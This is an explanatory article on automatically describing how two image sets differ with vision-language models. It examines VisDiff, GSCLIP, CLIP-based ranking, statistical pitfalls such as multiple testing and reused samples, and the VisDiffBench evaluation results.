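# Describing differences between image sets with vision-language models

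## What it means to describe how two image sets differ

Set difference captioning is the task of writing a short description that is true more often of one collection of images than of another. People who build and audit vision systems often need such descriptions, for example to learn how this year's photographs differ from last year's, or how the images a classifier gets wrong differ from the ones it gets right. The collections run to thousands of images, too many for anyone to examine carefully. Since 2022, researchers have tried to automate the task with vision-language models, which relate images to text either by generating text about an image or by placing images and sentences in one vector space.

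In *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used their program VisDiff to compare the most memorable quarter of the photographs in LaMem with the least memorable quarter. Khosla, Raju and colleagues (2015) assembled LaMem, a collection of about 60,000 photographs, for *Understanding and Predicting Image Memorability at a Large Scale*, a study of which pictures people remember. Participants reported whether they had already seen a given image. *Feature representations useful for predicting image memorability* (2023) explains that an image's memorability score is the average rate at which people recognized it when it was repeated, adjusted for the delay. VisDiff returned phrases such as "close-up of individual people", "tattoos on human skin" and "quirky and amusing objects" for the memorable photographs, and landscapes, cityscapes and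 "serene beach settings" for the forgettable ones.

Dunlap and colleagues then used the top 25 phrases from each side, 50 in all, as a classifier. They used a model called CLIP to find the phrase that best fit each test image, and labeled the image "memorable" or "forgettable" according to which side the phrase came from. The labels were correct for 89.8% of the test images. If those images came from the same two extreme quarters, as the two labels suggest, guessing would have been correct about 50% of the time.

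That is a strong result for fifty short phrases, but the check is not fully independent. VisDiff ranks phrases by how well CLIP's scores separate the two sets, and CLIP also did the sorting. The 89.8% shows that CLIP can separate the groups with these phrases, but not that people would find the pictures it matches to "humorous elements" funny. An independent check would have people, rather than the models that produced the description, mark the funny pictures and count them in each quarter.

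### The task

Call the set to describe the target set, A, and the set to compare it with the reference set, B. Let v(x, y) measure how well an image x satisfies a description y. In the simplest case v is 1 if the description is true of the image and 0 if it is false. Dunlap and colleagues define the difference score of y as

s(y) = average of v(x, y) over A − average of v(x, y) over B

and any description with a score above zero is, in the sense of the task, a valid one. With yes-or-no judgments the score is just a gap between two percentages. If 30% of the pedestrians in A wear hats and 10% of those in B do, "people wearing hats" scores 0.2. The description need not hold for every image in A, or even for most of them, and it may hold for plenty of images in B. It also has a direction: to describe B, one swaps the sets and starts again.

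Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, point out that a description of a large image set on its own is either trivial ("there are cars") or too exhaustive to use. A reference set determines which properties count as remarkable. The memorable photographs in LaMem stand out for close-ups of people when compared with forgettable ones, but would stand out mainly for being photographs when compared with oil paintings. Users therefore ask a question by choosing the two sets. For example, they can split images by location to learn how cars differ between two countries, or by accident record to learn what conditions contribute to accidents.

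A valid difference can still separate the sets poorly. Dunlap and colleagues compared photographs of dining tables from two versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. "Birthday party" was a valid difference, but "people posing for a picture" separated the two groups better. In a hypothetical case, if 4% of the target images and 1% of the reference images show birthday parties, the description is valid with a score of 0.03, but it doesn't apply to the other 96% of the target set. If 35% and 15% show people posing, the score is 0.2. Sorting by this score favours broad differences over narrow ones. This suits a user who wants the main contrast between two datasets, but is much less useful to a safety engineer, for whom a rare kind of image may be the one that matters.

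### Single pairs and statistical tests

Earlier research on captioning differences mostly compared two single images. Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018), in *Learning to Describe Differences Between Pairs of Similar Images*, paid crowdworkers to describe 13,192 pairs of frames from surveillance footage, which yielded sentences like "The blue truck is no longer there." Because the camera barely moves between frames, their program could compare the two frames pixel by pixel, group the changed pixels into clusters and write sentences about the clusters. Two sets of unrelated photographs can't be aligned this way. One could caption every pair of images across the sets, but as Truetsch and colleagues observe, the number of comparisons grows quadratically and the output is fragmented. Two sets of 1,000 images make a million pairs, and their captions would still have to be summarized.

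Describing differences within single pairs of images remains a separate field of research. *Different Changes Require Different Reasoning* (2026) reports results on the surveillance frames using CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. General-purpose models of the 2023 generation scored between 17.5 and 21.6 without special training, while a model fine-tuned for the task reached 51.4. *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026) supplies about 13,000 questions on pairs of images, with human-written captions for 1,200 pairs. These benchmarks measure how well a model notices whatever has changed. Set difference captioning requires nearly the opposite skill, because any two photographs differ in countless ways and the model must ignore almost all of those differences.

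A statistical two-sample test is another way to compare two sets. Its null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many such tests on images. Most of the methods they tried reduce each image to a few numbers, for instance the outputs of a trained classifier, and then test whether those numbers have the same distribution in both sets. As a baseline, they also ran the tests on the raw images. Rejecting the null hypothesis establishes that a shift exists. Rabanser and colleagues treated characterising the shift and judging whether it does harm as further steps. To characterise it, they trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart and selected the images it assigned most confidently to the new set. A person then has to look at those images and name what they share.

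Zhu, Liang and Zou (2022) wrote in *GSCLIP* that the usual tests answer a binary question and give little insight into what the shift is. They proposed describing the shift in sentences, a task they called "dataset explanation". Such descriptions can miss some shifts, however. The shifts that Rabanser and colleagues created included Gaussian noise and small adversarial changes to pixels. A statistical test can in principle detect these, but a captioning model would be unlikely to mention them. Two sets may therefore differ in a way that harms a classifier's performance even when a method finds no description worth reporting.

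### Captioning models and CLIP

Two kinds of vision-language model do most of the work in these methods, and their limits carry over to the descriptions.

VisDiff describes images in text using BLIP-2, a captioning model that Li, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *BLIP-2*. They built it from an existing image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors, and an existing language model. They kept both frozen, meaning that training didn't change their parameters, and trained only a small module between them, with 188 million parameters. The module uses 32 learned query vectors to extract the information most relevant to text from the encoder's output. It passes the results to the language model as if they were the start of a prompt, and the language model continues in words. The module is designed to compress the encoder's output. For one of the encoders they used, it reduces 257 vectors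 of 1,024 numbers each to 32 vectors of 768, less than a tenth as many numbers. The caption contains even less information, and a later stage that works from captions alone has no direct evidence of anything in the images that the captions omit.

CLIP measures how well a given sentence fits a given image, but it does not generate text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, so that both encoders produce vectors in the same space. A batch of N pairs gives N × N combinations of an image with a text, of which N are real pairs. Training raises the similarity between the image and text vectors in the real pairs and lowers it in the other N² − N combinations. They used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch had more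 than a billion combinations.

The similarity in question is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For an image vector e and a text vector t,

cosine similarity = (e · t) / (‖e‖ ‖t‖)

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The cosine similarity between an image and a sentence is what later sections call the CLIP score. It makes classification possible without any new training: one writes a sentence for each class, computes the scores and picks the highest. The LaMem test worked in just this way, with fifty phrases in place of class names.

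CLIP scores are meaningful only relative to one another, because they are not probabilities and there is no fixed score at which "humorous elements" becomes true of a photograph. VisDiff therefore ranks descriptions by AUROC, the chance that a random target image scores higher than a random reference image. An AUROC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means that every target image scores higher than every reference image. An AUROC of 0.7 for "vibrant colors" does not imply that 70% of the target images, or any other particular share, have vibrant colours.

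### The idea's origin in text

The general design came from research on text. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) looked for a description that is true more often of one body of text than of another. Their language model, GPT-3, could fit only five samples from each side in its input, far too few to establish a pattern. So they used one model, the proposer, to write candidate descriptions from small samples, and a second, the verifier, to check each candidate on 400 random pairs of texts. They tested this on 54 classification datasets for which people had already written descriptions. With a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 and no fine-tuning or verifier, at least one of the top five descriptions was close to the human one for 7% of the datasets. Fine-tuning and the verifier raised that to 61%, and a larger GPT-3 raised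 it further to 76%.

In one case the program's output was better than the accepted description. Researchers had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The program described the "subjective" class as quotes from film reviews and the "objective" class as plot summaries. Zhong and colleagues checked the paper that introduced SUBJ and found that its makers had collected the sentences from those two sources. This is a strong independent check because the paper's account of the data did not depend on the language models.

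A follow-up, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gave the proposer the user's goal and judged its descriptions on relevance to that goal as well as validity. For example, if the goal is to learn how the writing style of high-scoring essays differs from that of low-scoring ones, the description "achieves higher scores" is valid but useless. The paper also compares its automatic scores with human judgments, and the results are a reason for caution about other methods with the same design. In airline reviews, the model estimated the gap for "mentions lack of legroom" at 0.38, while crowdworkers put it at 0.16. The model's estimate was higher for all five differences that the paper discusses in detail. Across the 13 differences that passed a significance test, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 71%,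 so the automatic score is a fair guide to how the candidates rank but a poor guide to how large the differences are.

Zhong and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the approach could extend to vision. VisDiff does this with a proposer that suggests differences based on captions of small samples and a ranker that uses CLIP to score those differences on all the images.

### What the descriptions are for

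Most applications to images concern machine learning systems rather than human memory, and they differ mainly in which images make up sets A and B. To study dataset shift, one compares a new collection with an old one. To find an image generator's tendencies, one compares its images with those another generator made from the same prompts. To look for correlates of a classifier's errors, one compares the images it misclassified with those it classified correctly. In each case, someone will want to act on the description, for example by collecting different data or retraining the model.

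A true description of how two sets differ reports a correlation, so it does not by itself justify further conclusions about them. In an example from Zhong and colleagues' 2023 data, people wrote about happy moments in their lives, and women mentioned children or family more often than men did. Women might mention people of every kind more often, so this difference does not show that family matters more to women's relationships. The crowdworkers who judged the texts might also have helped create the difference by associating women's activities with family.

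The memorability phrases are open to the same doubt. According to *Memorability* (2021), LaMem's pictures came from sources that include Flickr photographs, a set of emotionally affective images and the Abnormal Objects Dataset. One of VisDiff's phrases for memorable images is "unconventional use of everyday items". Odd objects may themselves be memorable, or the phrase may partly mark pictures from one source that are memorable for some other reason, such as their framing. The description is true either way, but an advertiser who added an odd object to a dull photograph would make it more memorable only in the first case.

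To tell such cases apart, someone has to change the feature and see what happens. Zhong and colleagues did this in 2022 with a dataset of spam messages, after their program reported that the spam contained more hyperlinks. They gave a classifier trained on that dataset ten of their own research messages that contained links. It labelled all ten as spam, but none after the links were removed. Such a clean experiment is rarely possible with photographs, because removing a person also changes the background, the composition and often the apparent subject.

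## How GSCLIP and VisDiff find differences

GSCLIP and VisDiff both use a proposer to generate candidate descriptions and a ranker to order them. They differ most in where the candidates come from. GSCLIP's proposer uses no images, so it has to generate thousands of sentences to include a good one. VisDiff's proposer generates about thirty descriptions from captions of a small sample of each set.

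### GSCLIP

Zhu and colleagues designed GSCLIP for two sets that show the same main object, such as cats indoors and cats outdoors. Some of its candidate descriptions come from templates filled with the dataset's own labels. For CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the template "a photo of a ... with ..." gives "a photo of a male with black hair". Other candidates come from GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, which completes the start of a sentence, such as "a photo of a cat that". GSCLIP keeps the most probable completions, up to 3,700 per object. The templates ensure that a correct answer is available, which helps in testing the ranker, but users can't learn anything from them that the labels don't already record. GPT-2's completions can go beyond the labels, but they reflect what people write about cats in general, not what is in the photographs. Truetsch and colleagues accordingly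 describe GSCLIP as limited to a fixed vocabulary.

The ranker pairs each candidate with its negation, for example "a photo of a cat with grass" and "a photo of a cat without grass". CLIP turns the two sentences into vectors t and t′, and the program subtracts one from the other. For each image vector e it then computes the projection

P = | e · (t − t′) |

and runs a two-sample t-test on the projections from the two sets. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets had the same average projection. GSCLIP keeps candidates with a p-value below 0.05 and lists the smallest first.

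Without the vertical bars, the projection would be positive for an image that fits "with grass" better and negative for one that fits "without grass" better. The absolute value removes that sign, so an image that scores 0.02 in favour of grass gets the same projection as one that scores 0.02 against it. The test can therefore detect that two sets differ in something related to grass, but it can't determine which set has more grass.

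Negation is also a known weakness of CLIP. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested several CLIP models, including ones of the size GSCLIP uses, and found that they give "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same vector. In one four-way multiple-choice test, OpenAI's CLIP chose the right caption 82% of the time when that caption named something in the picture, but only 3% when it named something as missing. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, found evidence of a direction in CLIP's vector space associated with negation, but report that such models still typically fail at it.

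This matters for GSCLIP because subtracting two nearly equal vectors cancels most of what they share, including the grass in this case. The result could mainly reflect a general contrast between "with" and "without". Zhu and colleagues also tried pairing each candidate with a plain sentence, "a photo of a cat", so that the grass remains after subtraction. The two versions performed about equally well, so GSCLIP doesn't depend on negation, and the plain pairing looks safer.

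To test the ranker, Zhu and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of sets from MetaShift, a collection of natural images that groups each kind of object by what appears alongside it. When the candidates came only from templates (an average of 66 per object), the ranker put a correct answer first for 30% of the pairs (Acc@1) and in the top five for 63% (Acc@5). But they counted an answer as correct if it contained either set's label, so the test did not measure whether GSCLIP gets the direction right. If A shows cats on grass and B shows cats on sofas, "a photo of a cat with sofa" would count as correct, even though it is false of A.

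The lenient rule also makes guessing easier. If two of the 66 candidates name one of the sets, a random ordering would put one of them first about 3% of the time and in the top five about 15% of the time, so the MetaShift results are well above chance. The results are closer to chance on a companion dataset of object attributes, which has an average of only 14 candidates per object. GSCLIP's Acc@5 there was 71%, and a random ordering would reach about 60%.

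When Zhu and colleagues added GPT-2's sentences on MetaShift, Acc@1 fell to 28% and Acc@5 to 46%. They took the drop as a sign that GPT-2's sentences were good, since these must have outranked the template ones, but a wrong sentence can also outrank the right answer. Counting synonyms of the labels as correct raised the figures to 39% and 54%, which suggests that some of the new sentences were good and others were not. Dunlap and colleagues later wrote that GSCLIP struggles to produce descriptive language and that MetaShift contains significant noise.

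### How VisDiff proposes descriptions

VisDiff's proposer looks at some of the data before writing anything. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 20 images at random from the target set and 20 from the reference set.
2. Caption each image with BLIP-2, and discard captions that only repeat words.
3. Give the captions to GPT-4, marked "Group A" or "Group B", and ask for ten concepts that are more likely to be true of Group A.
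4. Do this three times with different samples, and pool the results into about 30 candidate descriptions.
5. Compute the CLIP score of every candidate with every image in both sets. Drop candidates that fail a t-test at the 0.05 level, and sort the rest by AUROC.

In one of the paper's examples, both sets show people on horses. The captions for A include "a group of jockeys and horses are racing on a green field", and those for B include "a person is riding a black horse in an arena". A good candidate would be "horse racing events".

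BLIP-2's captions average 41 characters, so GPT-4 has only about 1,600 characters per round from which to infer how the sets differ. Captions from another model, LLaVA-1.5, were almost ten times as long but worked only about as well overall. Performance got worse when Dunlap and colleagues put more than 20 captions per set into the prompt, and rounds after the third brought diminishing returns.

Three rounds cover at most 60 images from each set, however large the set is. If 1% of the target images share some property, there is a 55% chance that none of the 60 sampled target images shows it. The ranker uses every image, but it only scores the proposer's candidates, so it cannot recover a difference that the proposer missed.

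The prompt requires each candidate from GPT-4 to read like a caption and contain a single concept. GPT-4 must not begin a candidate with phrases such as "more of" or "presence of", list examples in parentheses, or comment on the captions themselves. Dunlap and colleagues also include corrected mistakes in the prompt, where "more realistic images" becomes "realistic images" and "various nature environments like lakes, forests, and mountains" becomes "nature".

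These rules follow from how the ranker works. CLIP compares a sentence with one image at a time, and no single image can be "more realistic" than a group. Zhong and colleagues had the same problem with text in 2022. By default, GPT-3 tended to write descriptions like "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". This makes two claims, the second about a whole group, but their verifier checked one text at a time. CLIP also learned from texts that accompany images, so phrases written like captions suit it better than phrases written like a report. In their prompt for comparing image generators, Dunlap and colleagues say that the candidate should be "a caption that can be fed into CLIP".

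Under these rules, VisDiff can miss real differences that belong to a set as a whole. For example, if one collection of dog photographs covers forty breeds and another covers five, "a wide variety of breeds" is true of the first collection but not of any picture in it, so VisDiff has no good way to score that description. The correction to "nature" also removes detail that a user might want, such as whether the pictures show lakes or mountains.

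GPT-4 did not always follow its instructions. For a comparison of two styles of bonsai tree, VisDiff's top description was "Repetition of 'bonsai' in the caption", which isn't about the images. This description still had an AUROC of 0.74. CLIP scores any text, even text that makes no sense as a description of a picture, so a high score does not show that a candidate is meaningful.

### Proposing from images or vectors

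Dunlap and colleagues also tried two proposers that skip the captions. The image-based proposer arranges the 40 sampled images into one picture, a grid of four rows and ten columns with A in the top two rows and B in the bottom two. A vision-language model, either LLaVA-1.5 or GPT-4V, then lists the differences between the sets. This avoids losing information in captioning, but each photograph fills only a fortieth of the picture, so fine detail disappears.

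The feature-based proposer averages BLIP-2's image vectors for each sample, subtracts B's average from A's, and uses BLIP-2's language model to put the result into words. Dunlap and colleagues suggest that this works when A has something that B lacks. For example, subtracting photographs of objects from clip-art versions of the same objects leaves roughly "clipart". The subtraction is much less useful when each set has its own content, because "cat" minus "dog" doesn't correspond to anything a person could name.

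The final version of VisDiff uses captions because they gave the best results on the hardest pairs of image sets in its benchmark (covered in the next section) and cost less than GPT-4V.

### Ranking by AUROC

The ranker has to turn thousands of CLIP scores into one number for each candidate. Suppose A and B contain three images each, and a candidate has these scores:

A: 0.31, 0.28, 0.22
B: 0.27, 0.21, 0.20

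There are nine ways to pair an image from A with one from B. The A images with scores of 0.31 and 0.28 are each higher than all three B images, which accounts for six pairs. The A image with a score of 0.22 is higher than the B images at 0.21 and 0.20 but lower than the one at 0.27. The A image therefore has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tied pair would count as half.

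AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the top score in A were 0.50 instead of 0.31, the gap between the two averages would grow from 0.04 to 0.11, but the AUROC would still be 0.89. Dunlap and colleagues also tried ranking by the gap between averages and by the p-value of the t-test. AUROC did slightly better on most of the benchmark.

VisDiff ranked "Images of seagulls in flight" above the more general "birds in flight" when set A showed birds in the sky and set B showed airplanes in the sky. Dunlap and colleagues attribute such mistakes to AUROC's sensitivity to outliers, but AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a few extreme scores can hardly change it. A more likely reason is that a description can score well without being true of the images. A photograph of a pigeon may fit "seagulls in flight" poorly and still fit it better than any photograph of an airplane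 does. If the bird photograph fits better in nearly every pairing of an image from A with one from B, the AUROC is close to 1, even if few of the birds are seagulls. Dunlap and colleagues also note that small changes in wording can shift CLIP's scores considerably, which could explain why two such similar phrases ranked differently.

The two alternative rankers use yes-or-no questions. The image-based ranker gives LLaVA-1.5 each image with the question "Does this image contain ...?", with the candidate concept filled in. The caption-based ranker uses BLIP-2 to caption each image and the language model Vicuna-1.5 to judge whether the caption contains the concept. Vicuna's prompt includes worked examples, some of which allow loose matches, such as counting "a smartphone in the forest" as a match for "an ipod in the forest".

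Yes-or-no answers are easier to interpret than CLIP scores, because the difference score is then a gap between two percentages. It determines the AUROC:

AUROC = 0.5 + (difference score) / 2

so a difference score of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.6. By the same formula, a property found in 4% of A and 1% of B could not exceed 0.515, even with a perfect judge. Yes-or-no answers also treat a borderline case and an obvious one alike. Dunlap and colleagues credit CLIP's better rankings mainly to its continuous scores, which allow finer distinctions between images.

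### What each ranker costs

The CLIP ranker also needs far less compute. It encodes each image and each candidate once, then compares the stored vectors. For 30 candidates and 20,000 images, that makes 20,030 encodings. The 600,000 comparisons are simple arithmetic and take very little time. A question-answering ranker has to run its model on every combination of candidate and image, which means 600,000 calls. The caption-based version also needs 20,000 captions.

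With M candidates and N images, the number of model runs grows as M + N for CLIP and as M × N for the question-answering rankers. Adding 30 candidates would require 30 more text encodings with CLIP, or another 600,000 calls with LLaVA-1.5, which would take nearly 17 hours at a hypothetical ten calls a second. A compromise that needs fewer calls would be to rank all the candidates with CLIP, then ask yes-or-no questions about only the best few on a sample of the images.

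Proposing differences takes only a small share of VisDiff's model runs, with 120 captions and three requests to GPT-4. Bisht, Li and colleagues nevertheless object in *CCDiff* to the time and tokens that methods based on language models use. A later section describes their alternative.

### False positives and reused images

VisDiff tests about thirty candidates at the 0.05 level without correcting for the number of tests. If A and B were a random split of one collection, with no real difference between them, and each candidate had a 5% chance of passing, an average of 1.5 of the thirty would pass. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 79%. Many candidates are near-paraphrases that pass or fail together, which lowers that chance but leaves the average at 1.5. GSCLIP uses the same threshold on far more sentences, and 3,700 candidates would produce an average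 of 185 false positives.

The Bonferroni method, a standard correction for multiple tests, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of thirty candidates would need a p-value below 0.0017. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on one another. Carlson (2025) observes in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* that guarding against the worst possible dependence reduces statistical power, so the method misses more real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, another standard correction, is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results, but it relies on assumptions about how the tests depend on one another.

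VisDiff also uses some images twice, which creates a bias that correcting for the number of tests does not remove. The proposer suggests differences it finds in the sampled images, and the ranker then counts those same images as evidence. The bias is serious for small sets but negligible for large ones. Suppose 10% of the people in both sets wear hats, but by chance a sample of 20 images from A has five hats and a sample of 20 from B has none. GPT-4 will probably propose "people wearing hats". If each set has 100 images and the remaining 80 in each include eight hats, the totals are 13 and 8, a gap of five percentage points that comes entirely from the samples. With 10,000 images per set, the same samples would produce a gap of only 0.05 points.

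Carlson, who works on methods for economists, calls the remedy a "firewall" between generating hypotheses and testing them. VisDiff could add one by leaving the sampled images out of the ranking. This would remove at most 60 images from each set, which is only 0.6% of a set of 10,000, but three rounds of sampling would remove about half the images from a set of 100.

That separation would fail for a method that passes scores back to its proposer. *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which adapts VisDiff to chest X-rays, does this. After each round, the proposer receives the five or ten best-scoring candidates and uses them to write new ones. Since the scores come from every image in both sets, every image influences the later candidates. A valid test would need images set aside before the first round. Such images would also help with plain VisDiff, because the best AUROC among thirty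 candidates is probably partly luck and should fall somewhat on new images.

In their 2023 work on text, Zhong and colleagues built in this separation. Their program used half of each body of text to propose 60 candidates, which it tested at a threshold of 0.001. An average of 0.06 of the 60 would pass by chance alone. The researchers kept the other half for validation by crowdworkers. They selected 21 promising discoveries to validate and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 10% limit on false discoveries. Thirteen passed and eight, more than a third, failed. Those eight were not necessarily false, since the budget allowed fewer than 200 samples for each.

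Dunlap and colleagues used new images in one case, a comparison of two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They proposed descriptions from images made with one collection of prompts, then scored them again on images made with another. The AUROCs of the top five descriptions changed by no more than 0.02. This is good evidence that those differences were not due to chance in the first sample, although CLIP scored both sets of images and could have made the same mistake on each.

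With large sets, the problem is instead that almost any difference becomes statistically significant. The table gives the approximate AUROC at which a candidate passes a two-sided t-test, assuming the scores in both sets are normally distributed with equal variance.

| Images per set | AUROC needed at 0.05 | AUROC needed at 0.0017 (Bonferroni, 30 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.578 | 0.623 |
| 1,000 | 0.525 | 0.540 |
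| 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.513 |

With 10,000 images per set, a candidate passes the t-test when a random target image outscores a random reference image only 50.8% of the time (an AUROC of 0.508). The Bonferroni correction raises this threshold only slightly. Someone auditing a large dataset would do better to decide beforehand on the smallest AUROC worth acting on, and to use the t-test only to rule out chance.

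A small p-value also doesn't show that the model judged the data correctly. In the airline reviews that Zhong and colleagues studied, the inflated estimate for complaints about legroom had a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁵. Testing more reviews with the same model would have made the p-value smaller without correcting the estimate.

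## How accurate VisDiff is when the answer is known

To measure how often VisDiff finds the right difference, Dunlap and colleagues built VisDiffBench, a benchmark of 187 pairs of image sets whose differences are known in advance. They obtained their scores in 2023, using the models of that year.

### How the benchmark was made

For 150 of the pairs, they asked GPT-4 to write two sentences that differ in one respect, and collected the top 100 Bing image results for each. The sentence behind set A is the correct answer. GPT-4's instructions ruled out pairs like "mountains in winter" and "beaches in summer", which differ in both scene and season. The researchers adjusted the difficulty levels by hand, with 50 pairs at each level:

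- Easy: "dogs playing in a park" and "cats playing in a park"
- Medium: "SUVs on a road" and "sedans on a road"
- Hard: "people practicing yoga in a mountainous setting" and "people meditating in a mountainous setting"

The other 37 pairs mostly concern style or setting. Fourteen use ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet's objects in forms such as paintings, cartoons, tattoos and toys. Each compares 500 of these renditions with 500 ordinary ImageNet images of the same 200 classes. The remaining 23 use ImageNet*, a collection of synthetic variations on ImageNet images, for example with the object in the snow or at dusk.

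Some of the hard pairs are questionable. Merlot and Cabernet Sauvignon look much alike in a glass. Another pair contrasts acoustic guitars with classical guitars, but a classical guitar is a kind of acoustic guitar, so "acoustic guitars being played" is true of both sets. To check the answers, Dunlap and colleagues had three people examine every pair. Each person wrote down up to five differences, usually one or two, before seeing the benchmark's answer. On average, the annotators judged 96% of the answers correct and 93% the best description of the difference. In 76% of cases, the answer matched a description that the annotator had already written.

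### The language-model judge

GPT-4 also grades VisDiff's descriptions. It receives the description and the two sentences that define the pair, but no images. A full match scores 1, and a description that is right but too broad or too narrow scores 0.5. If A shows dogs in the snow and B shows dogs next to cats, "dogs in winter time" scores 1, while "animals in the snow" and "golden retrievers on a ski slope" score 0.5. Acc@1 is the average score of the top description, and Acc@5 is the average of the best score among the top five.

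These figures include half marks, so they can overstate the share of pairs that VisDiff solved. With an Acc@1 of 61%, VisDiff could have solved as many as 61% of the pairs and missed the rest, or as few as 22% and earned half marks on the other 78%.

On a sample of 200 descriptions, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the average score from four people. The correlation was 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and only 0.14 for BLEU-4, an older measure that counts shared word sequences. But a judge that is consistently too generous can still have a high correlation with people's scores. Truetsch and colleagues checked agreement more directly, using a different judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b, on over 1,000 descriptions for VisDiffBench. It gave the same score as a person 80.3% of the time, with an average error of 0.104. The average error would have been 0.099 if every disagreement had been by half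 a mark, so the judge almost never marked a description fully right when the person marked it wrong, or the reverse.

A bigger concern is that GPT-4 wrote the sentences, proposed the candidates and graded the results. The annotators' approval shows that the answers are mostly sound, but not that the benchmark covers the kinds of difference that matter to users. If GPT-4 tends to miss a kind of difference, that difference is unlikely to appear in the benchmark or among the candidates proposed when VisDiff runs on real data. GPT-4's grading also can't give credit for a true difference that the sentences don't mention. If the yoga photographs happened to include more sunsets, "people exercising at sunset" would correctly describe the set but lose marks.

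### Results

The table gives Acc@1 and Acc@5 in percent for each combination of proposer and ranker that Dunlap and colleagues tested. The last row is the final version of VisDiff.

| Proposer | Ranker | Easy | Medium | Hard | ImageNet-R and ImageNet* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based (BLIP-2) | CLIP | 48 / 69 | 13 / 33 | 12 / 23 | 68 / 85 |
| Image grid (LLaVA-1.5) | CLIP | 71 / 81 | 39 / 49 | 28 / 43 | 27 / 39 |
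| Image grid (GPT-4V) | CLIP | 95 / 100 | 75 / 87 | 57 / 74 | 86 / 92 |
| Captions (BLIP-2 and GPT-4) | Questions about captions (Vicuna-1.5) | 60 / 92 | 49 / 77 | 31 / 61 | 42 / 70 |
| Captions (BLIP-2 and GPT-4) | Questions about images (LLaVA-1.5) | 78 / 99 | 58 / 80 | 38 / 62 | 78 / 88 |
| Captions (BLIP-2 and GPT-4) | CLIP | 88 / 99 | 75 / 86 | 61 / 80 | 78 / 96 |

VisDiff distinguished some closely related sets, such as salmon sushi and tuna sushi, or Rolex and Omega watches. On the hard pairs, Acc@5 was higher than Acc@1 because the best answer was often in the top five but not first, so a user should read at least five descriptions.

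The caption-based proposer beat the feature-based proposer and the LLaVA-1.5 grid by a large margin on every part of the benchmark, but GPT-4V had a higher Acc@1 than captions on the easy pairs and the ImageNet pairs. Dunlap and colleagues nevertheless write that captions beat all the alternatives by a large margin on every part. On the hard pairs, captions led GPT-4V by four points in Acc@1, a difference of two correct answers out of 50, which could easily be chance. When Truetsch and colleagues repeated the comparison on driving images with 2025 models, captions had no clear advantage over images, as a later section describes.

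The choice of ranker made a larger difference. With the same caption-based proposer, Acc@1 on the hard pairs was 61% when the ranker used CLIP, 38% when it used questions about the images and 31% when it used questions about the captions.

VisDiff's accuracy can't be compared directly with the human annotators' because the two were scored differently. VisDiff's Acc@1 over the whole benchmark, weighted by the number of pairs, is 75%, while the annotators scored 76%, which Dunlap and colleagues call indicative of human performance. Acc@1 allows one description, but an annotator could write up to five and succeed with any of them. Annotators also read the answer and then decided for themselves whether their own descriptions matched it, whereas GPT-4 graded VisDiff's descriptions and could award half marks. Acc@5, which is 90% over the whole benchmark, isn't a fair comparison either, because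 most annotators wrote only one or two descriptions. A fair comparison would give people and VisDiff the same number of attempts and have the same judge grade both.

### Why subtracting image vectors works for style

The feature-based proposer, which puts the difference between the sets' average image vectors into words, had an Acc@1 of 68% on the ImageNet pairs and only 12% on the hard pairs. To see why, suppose that an image's vector is roughly the sum of one part for the objects in it and one for its style. In the previous section's example, with clip art in A and photographs of the same kinds of object in B,

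average of A − average of B ≈ (objects + clip art) − (objects + photograph) = clip art − photograph

Subtracting the vector for photographs from the vector for clip art of the same objects cancels the objects and leaves a vector that points towards clip art. Subtracting the photographic part does little harm, because captions seldom mention that a picture is a photograph. With cats in a park and dogs in a park, the subtraction cancels the park and leaves "cat minus dog". No picture has a vector like that, so a language model that learned to describe pictures has no suitable words for it.

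Other research partly supports the assumption that vectors add up in this way. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that in CLIP-style models the vector for a phrase is close to the sum of the vectors for its words, and that a background keeps much the same direction whatever object is in front of it. The paper describes similar behaviour in the image encoders. *StyleComposer* (2026), however, reports that the same change of colour or texture moved an image's CLIP vector in different directions depending on the scene. Averaging 20 images per set probably smooths out some of that variation, which would help the feature-based proposer with style.

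In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether vector arithmetic can solve analogies with images as it can with text. In many text models, the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" is close to "woman" minus "man", so adding that difference to "man" gives a vector close to "woman". For images, they collected about five to ten pictures of each of 746 concepts and averaged their vectors. For each of 15,455 analogies, they computed where the fourth concept's vector should be and checked whether that concept was among the ten nearest. Every text model succeeded on more than 75% of the analogies, and every vision model on less than 45%. Guessing would succeed on about 1%, so the image vectors have some of this structure, but much less than the text vectors.

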